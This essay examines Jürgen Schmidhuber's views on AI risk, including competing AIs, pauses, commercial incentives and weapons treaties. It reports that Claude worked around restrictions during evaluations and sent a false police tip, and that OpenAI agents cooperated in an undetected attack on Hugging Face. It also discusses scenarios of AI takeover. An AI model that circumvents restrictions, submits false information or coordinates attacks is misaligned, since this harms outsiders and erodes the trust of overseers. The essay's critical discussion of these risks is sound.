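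This passage is hard to reconcile with harmless indifference. In Schmidhuber's ant comparison, AIs leave people alone because they have no reason to bother with them. In this passage, he expects many AIs to have goals that conflict with ours, and expects the winners to be those best at gathering resources and multiplying. Such a contest would not favour AIs that hold back for our sake. Suppose two AIs have industries of equal size that double every month, and one pauses for a month to avoid wrecking the biosphere. It falls to half its rival's size and stays there while both keep growing at that rate, so it holds a third of the total instead of half. If it had no rival, it would lose almost nothing in the long run by pausing. Greenblatt says that slight concern for people might not save them in this kind of race, among AIs that cannot coordinate.

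Schmidhuber expects AIs to collaborate as well as compete, which might make the contest between them gentler. Some AIs may still be fascinated with life, and they might defend the Earth or bargain with the rest to keep industry away from it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested that an AI known to have betrayed its makers would find it harder to do business with other AIs. People's safety would then depend on some AIs restraining others, and Schmidhuber gives no reason to expect the protective ones to be strong enough.

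### The replies of 2011

In the long discussion that followed the interview, one commenter agreed with the passage about competing AIs but was shocked that Schmidhuber had not gone on to say that anyone who finds the recipe should not publish it. The complaint is reasonable, since his whole prediction begins with somebody posting the code. Secrecy would only delay the recipe's spread if others could rediscover it, and would give great power to whoever kept it. But Schmidhuber offered no argument against secrecy, and the commenter suspected that academics could not even conceive of refusing to publish.

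Another commenter sensed a contradiction, because in the same interview Schmidhuber gave a high probability to an AI improving itself from human level or below to massively superhuman intelligence within hours or days, sometime in the next few decades. An AI that far ahead could take control before it had any serious competitors. Somebody replied that this depended on the speed, because the world is big and an AI without physical means could face practical obstacles.

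Schmidhuber's two forecasts can both be true if AI's intelligence grows quickly and its physical power grows slowly. But if one AI gets far enough ahead to stop the others, its initial values matter more than anything else. Making that AI friendly would then be well worth trying, even if nobody could make every AI friendly.

Schmidhuber had also written that a blueprint already existed for an AI that solves almost all problems almost as quickly as the best possible algorithm, apart from an additive constant that is negligible for big enough problems. A commenter objected that the constant could involve numbers like 2 to the power of a million. No computer could complete that many steps in the lifetime of the universe. Schmidhuber had admitted that the constant mattered for many real-world problems, but hoped that practical versions might come soon. Until they do, the Gödel machine's guarantee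 of stable values applies to a design that is impractical to run.

### A step towards greater complexity

Schmidhuber ends his passage on competing AIs by saying that the survivors will define in hindsight which values are good. He seems at ease with the possibility that humans will have no say. In his *Scientific American* essay, he writes that people will play no significant role in spreading intelligence across the cosmos, and adds, "But that's OK." He asks readers to see civilisation as an important but not final step on the universe's path towards higher complexity. Some people may hope to join the AIs by uploading their minds, but they would eventually have to change beyond recognition to compete.

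He was just as cheerful in Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber*, from April 2017. He said that humans would no longer be at the summit of creation, and that he was not sure staying there was desirable anyway. He thought people should be delighted to be part of such a gigantic process. He said he was not worried at all and that nobody else had reason to be.

Someone can accept a smaller role for humanity and still object to its extinction. Schmidhuber compares the rise of AI to the origin of life, but he doesn't mention that bacteria still exist long after larger organisms evolved. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar distinction in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, another supplement to their book. They endorse the idea of one day building minds that surpass humanity, but they call wiping out humanity a "grotesque tragedy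 in its own right".

They also doubt that a superintelligence would necessarily be conscious. If it weren't, its robot factories could fill the galaxy with complexity that nobody would experience. Schmidhuber could point to his machines of 1991 that he calls conscious, but he means only that they represent themselves in their model of the world and use that model to plan. That definition leaves open whether such a machine feels anything, which a person asked to welcome it as humanity's successor might reasonably want to know.

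## Why he rejects extinction warnings and pauses, and what he fears instead

Schmidhuber expects people to lose their leading role, but he avoids saying how likely they are to die out. Asked in the 2011 *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* for the probability that badly made AI would wipe out humanity, he answered, "Low for the next few months."

Almost any pessimist could agree with that. Constantin reports that Hinton puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the coming decades at 10 to 20 percent. Spread evenly over thirty years, a 10 percent risk is about 0.03 percent a month, so Hinton could also call the risk low for the next few months. Schmidhuber's answer does not address the risk over the decades after that. When Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, objected that Hinton's estimate had no basis in science, Hinton replied that nobody would board a bus with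 a 10 percent chance of crashing.

His other answers in the 2011 interview were less reassuring, and a pessimist could accept them. He guessed that the risks from AI were less predictable than other existential risks, such as those from advanced nanotechnology. He also expected rapid self-improvement within decades and saw no hope of making every AI friendly.

### What changed by 2023 and 2024

In an interview with Machine Learning Street Talk recorded on 15 June 2023, about two weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction appeared, Schmidhuber said that nobody could stop AI but that people could channel it for the good of humankind, because commercial incentives favour AI that people like. This argument does not appear in his 2011 answers. In a later episode, he called a single all-powerful superintelligence unrealistic and predicted many AIs with different goals.

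He kept some of his earlier doubts. He conceded to MLST that "there is no proof that we will be safe forever". The hosts said he supports research on alignment, the effort to make AIs pursue the goals people intend, but sees limits to how much anyone can control advanced systems. In July 2024 he told Jazzyear, a Chinese technology publication, that AI "currently" posed no new existential threats. His serious answers thus keep the time limit from his 2011 joke, but the warnings he rejects are mostly about machines that nobody has built yet.

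Schmidhuber's view of the speed of change may have shifted too. In 2011 he thought self-improvement could take hours or days. In his September 2026 note, he writes that full self-improvement will also need hardware that improves itself in the physical world. He made a similar point to *Der Spiegel* in July. According to Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, he expects the real leap once robots can operate the machines and tools that only people can operate now, and so build more robots. Nobody can build a mine or a chip factory in a few hours, so this suggests a slower transition that people would see coming.

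However, software can do damage before the robots arrive. Schlak also reports that the July attack by OpenAI's agents went unnoticed for several days. In the article, Schmidhuber discusses self-improvement but not this incident or the risks.

### Buyers want AI that serves them

Schmidhuber made the commercial argument most fully in his 2024 BBVA talk. He argued that companies want to sell AI and people buy only what they think is good for them, so companies compete to make AI that helps people. He gave two good examples. Fifteen years ago he had to show Chinese taxi drivers a picture of his hotel, but now he and the driver can talk through a phone. In 2012 his team won a competition to find potentially dangerous cells in images of breast tissue, using a network that had no medical knowledge before the team trained it on examples.

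But buyers reward a product for how well it serves them, even though it may harm other people. Coal-fired power stations, for example, supplied the electricity their customers paid for but also released carbon dioxide into the air everyone shares. Schmidhuber himself is working on a project that uses AI to find better catalysts for extracting carbon dioxide from the air.

In October 2026, Anthropic reported a small case of harm to outsiders in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and internal use, its model Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, one version sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*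 (October 2026). The police were not the customers here, so they could not punish Anthropic by taking their business elsewhere. The market might not correct the habit either, because customers who want a job finished may like an AI that gets around obstacles.

Schmidhuber could reply that Anthropic behaved as his argument predicts. It published the incidents and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, and a company that depends on its customers' trust has good reason to do both. The harm was also slight, since the site marked the tip as spam. Still, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. A company and its customers may both want a well-behaved AI without the company knowing how to make one.

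Commercial incentives also favour the machines that Schmidhuber expects to leave people behind. He told Jazzyear there would be "enormous commercial pressure" to build self-replicating hardware, because its owners would become very rich. The bias towards AI that people like would last only while people were the most important customers. In the economy he predicts, billions of times larger than today's, AIs would probably trade mostly with each other.

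### The 95 percent and the bad actors

Schmidhuber often says that 95 percent of AI research aims to make human lives longer, healthier and easier. At the BBVA talk he assigned the other 5 percent to weapons, without giving a source for either figure. Even if the figures are right, it is hard to keep the two kinds of research apart. Pattern recognition can find dangerous cells in a tissue sample but also camouflaged tanks, which was one of his own examples in that talk. A small share of the research could also do a large share of the harm, as it could if one biology laboratory in twenty were developing smallpox as a weapon.

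Schmidhuber accepts that the same AI tools can be used for good or harm. In May 2023 Fox News repeated his remark to the *Guardian* that bad actors can use the tools that now improve lives, "but they can also be used against the bad actors". This is a good reply where defence is about as easy as attack. A bank, for example, can use AI to spot fraud as well as a criminal can use it to commit fraud. But the reply fails for the hydrogen bomb, his favourite example of a dangerous technology, because having one doesn't let a country stop another bomb, only threaten to retaliate.

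The reply also depends on the defenders' AI being on their side. If it isn't, Schmidhuber has to rely on the many rival AIs he expects to keep one another in check. But AIs aren't rivals just because there are many of them. The hundreds of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together.

### Children and airbags

When Jazzyear suggested to Schmidhuber that human-level AI might leave no room for trial and error, he compared the concern to refusing to have children because one of them might become a serial killer. He said that educating AIs in a friendly, rational and responsible way would greatly increase the chance that they benefit society.

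The comparison is fair in that no parent can demand proof of how a child will behave. But a child is born with human feelings, grows up among people at least as strong as itself, and cannot make a thousand copies of itself. Societies survive serial killers because everyone else outnumbers them and can lock them up, but Schmidhuber expects AIs to become too powerful for that.

Trial and error has worked well for ordinary machines. At the BBVA talk, Schmidhuber gave the example of airbags, which occasionally kill someone, such as a driver trapped by the inflated bag after the car lands in a river. Spain made them compulsory anyway because, by his rough guess, they cut road deaths from twenty a day to five. He expects medical AI to follow the same path, with doctors checking its work until the statistics justify letting it work unsupervised. So he doesn't object to regulators holding an AI back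 until it has passed its tests. But relying on statistics only works for accidents that happen often and leave survivors to learn from them. Constantin quotes Hinton's objection that if AI takes over, "you don't get a second chance".

### The older danger

Schmidhuber says he is much more worried about hydrogen bombs than about AI. He told the BBVA audience that a single bomb could destroy a city of ten million people within milliseconds, and that a nuclear war could wipe out most of civilisation within two hours, without any AI. He told Jazzyear that he had said this for decades. In 2011, however, he did not mention the bombs when an interviewer asked him to compare AI with other existential risks. An anonymous expert wrote to the same interviewer that humanity was much more likely to destroy itself by other means in the meantime.

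Hydrogen bombs are the more immediate danger, since somebody could launch them today. But Schmidhuber is comparing them with today's AI, and by his own forecast AI will become far more powerful, while a hydrogen bomb will do roughly what it did sixty years ago. Governments can also address both dangers. The extinction statement of May 2023 named nuclear war alongside AI, and AI could make nuclear war more likely, for example if one country feared that a rival's AI would soon locate all its hidden missiles.

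### The case against a pause

In *Governments and companies won't stop the AI race*, written for the Swiss news site SWI swissinfo.ch, Schmidhuber replied to the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. He predicted that many researchers, companies and governments would ignore the letter completely. He objected to its frequent use of "we", arguing that there is no "we" that everyone can identify with because people have incompatible ideas of what is good. If governments tried to impose a pause, he said, one great power would object that another might carry on in secret and gain an advantage. He added that a moratorium would only hurt Switzerland, which by 2020 was publishing far more papers per person at major AI conferences than any other country.

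Schmidhuber was right that no leading laboratory would stop, and Hinton saw the same obstacle. Fortune (2023) reported in May that Hinton considered a pause "utterly unrealistic" and had said that China would not stop if the United States did. But Hinton also said that he regarded AI as an existential risk. The difficulty of a pause is therefore no evidence that AI is safe, and it makes matters worse if AI is dangerous.

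How hard a pause would be depends on why the powers are racing. If A would keep racing even if it were certain B had stopped, A will break any promise to pause that nobody can enforce. But if A would prefer that both stopped, and races only because B might be cheating, reliable inspections would remove its reason to race. Schmidhuber describes A as fearing a secret advantage, which fits the second, more hopeful case. His conclusion would then depend on whether inspectors could detect secret training.

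Schmidhuber's rule that computing gets ten times cheaper every five years suggests that a pause would become harder to enforce over time. If training a dangerous model today takes a data centre with 100,000 chips, then in ten years the money that now buys 1,000 chips would buy enough computing power to do it. Inspectors would find such a small facility much harder to locate, so a pause of a few years would be easier to enforce than a permanent one.

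Schmidhuber also objects that stopping AI research would sacrifice its benefits. A six-month pause would leave people with the translation and cancer detection they already have, but delaying further benefits could still lead to many deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths, getting it six months later would mean 15 million more deaths. With eight billion people alive, a pause would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.2 percentage points to save as many, not counting future generations. Someone who shares Hinton's estimate of the risk could easily believe that a well-used pause would do this, but someone who thinks the risk is close to zero could not. The argument about benefits therefore depends on an estimate of the risk, which Schmidhuber declines to give.

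He has also questioned the motives of people who sign such letters. He told MLST that some of them were "just seeking attention", since stories of AI disaster attract more of it than documentaries about healthcare. That may be true, but their warnings could still be right.

### Attempts to slow down in 2026

"You cannot stop it," Schmidhuber told the *Guardian* in 2023. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. So a leading company can pause temporarily despite competition. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous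 capabilities by a median of two to three days. That estimate supports Schmidhuber's view that a pause achieves little unless competitors join in.

Legislation could make some of them join in. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), members of the US Congress have put forward three major proposals that would let the government block dangerous models. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also let it require limits on how fast capabilities grow. None is law, and an American law would not stop a laboratory in China from training a model.

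Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in his newsletter in 2026 that about 1,337 employees of AI laboratories had asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included chief scientists and co-founders from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Schmidhuber's objection to a pause is that Great Power A cannot trust Great Power B, and the signatories are asking for the means to overcome that distrust.

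The 400 scientists who signed October's letter, including Hinton and Bengio, asked for an international body, a narrower measure than a pause. According to Constantin, it would set rules for containing models capable of hacking and keep a record of failures. The press coverage doesn't show whether Schmidhuber signed, and the absence of his name would not mean he had refused. His published objections to a moratorium don't establish what he thinks of such a body, because countries could continue to develop AI under its rules.

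### The weapons letter he signed

Schmidhuber did sign an earlier appeal for international rules. The Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) lists him with four co-founders of NNAISENSE, alongside Hinton, Bengio and Musk. It warns that autonomous weapons could allow war on a larger scale than ever and faster than humans can comprehend, and asks governments to prevent an arms race and "find a way to protect us all". The letter does not use the word "ban", but the accompanying press release, the Future of Life Institute's *Killer robots* (2017), describes it as a call for one.

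This is hard to reconcile with his reply to the pause letter. In 2017 he signed a letter that referred to "us all" and urged rival powers to restrain themselves, but six years later he rejected an appeal to a common "we" and argued that rival powers would not hold back. He had not forgotten signing letters about AI weapons, because he mentioned them in the same article. He may think that a weapon is easier to condemn than a technology that also detects cancer. But his main objection to the pause letter was that people would ignore it, and he had as much reason to expect that of the 2017 letter.

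By 2024 Schmidhuber had given up on stopping the arms race in AI weapons. He told the BBVA audience that both sides in Ukraine were using drones with AI, and that nobody could stop them because for them it was a matter of life and death. He found drones that try to pick out a single face in a crowd worrying "in many, many ways", but he thought no AI weapon on the horizon was remotely as destructive as a hydrogen bomb. His statements show more concern about nuclear bombs, and about bad actors generally, than about military AI. Hinton has asked more of governments, calling on them to commit to not building battlefield robots (Fortune, October 2023).

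Governments have since made some slow progress. On 21 November 2026, nine years after the letter, a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) that experts have two years to draft a text. The conference did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding. Russia has resisted binding rules, and the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement.

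Unlike a pause in AI development, rules for weapons let governments forbid a particular use and keep the technology. An army could give up drones that choose their own targets and still use AI to navigate or translate. Governments have more reason to refuse a pause on more powerful models, because they would lose possible advances in medicine and industry as well as military ones.

However, compliance may be harder to check for weapons than for AI training. A drone that waits for a human to approve each strike can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update can remove the need for approval. Training the most advanced models still takes large data centres, which use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. Armies at war also have a stronger motive to cheat than companies competing for customers. Schmidhuber's reasoning about rival powers implies that the weapons rules he once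 supported should be harder to enforce than a short pause in training.
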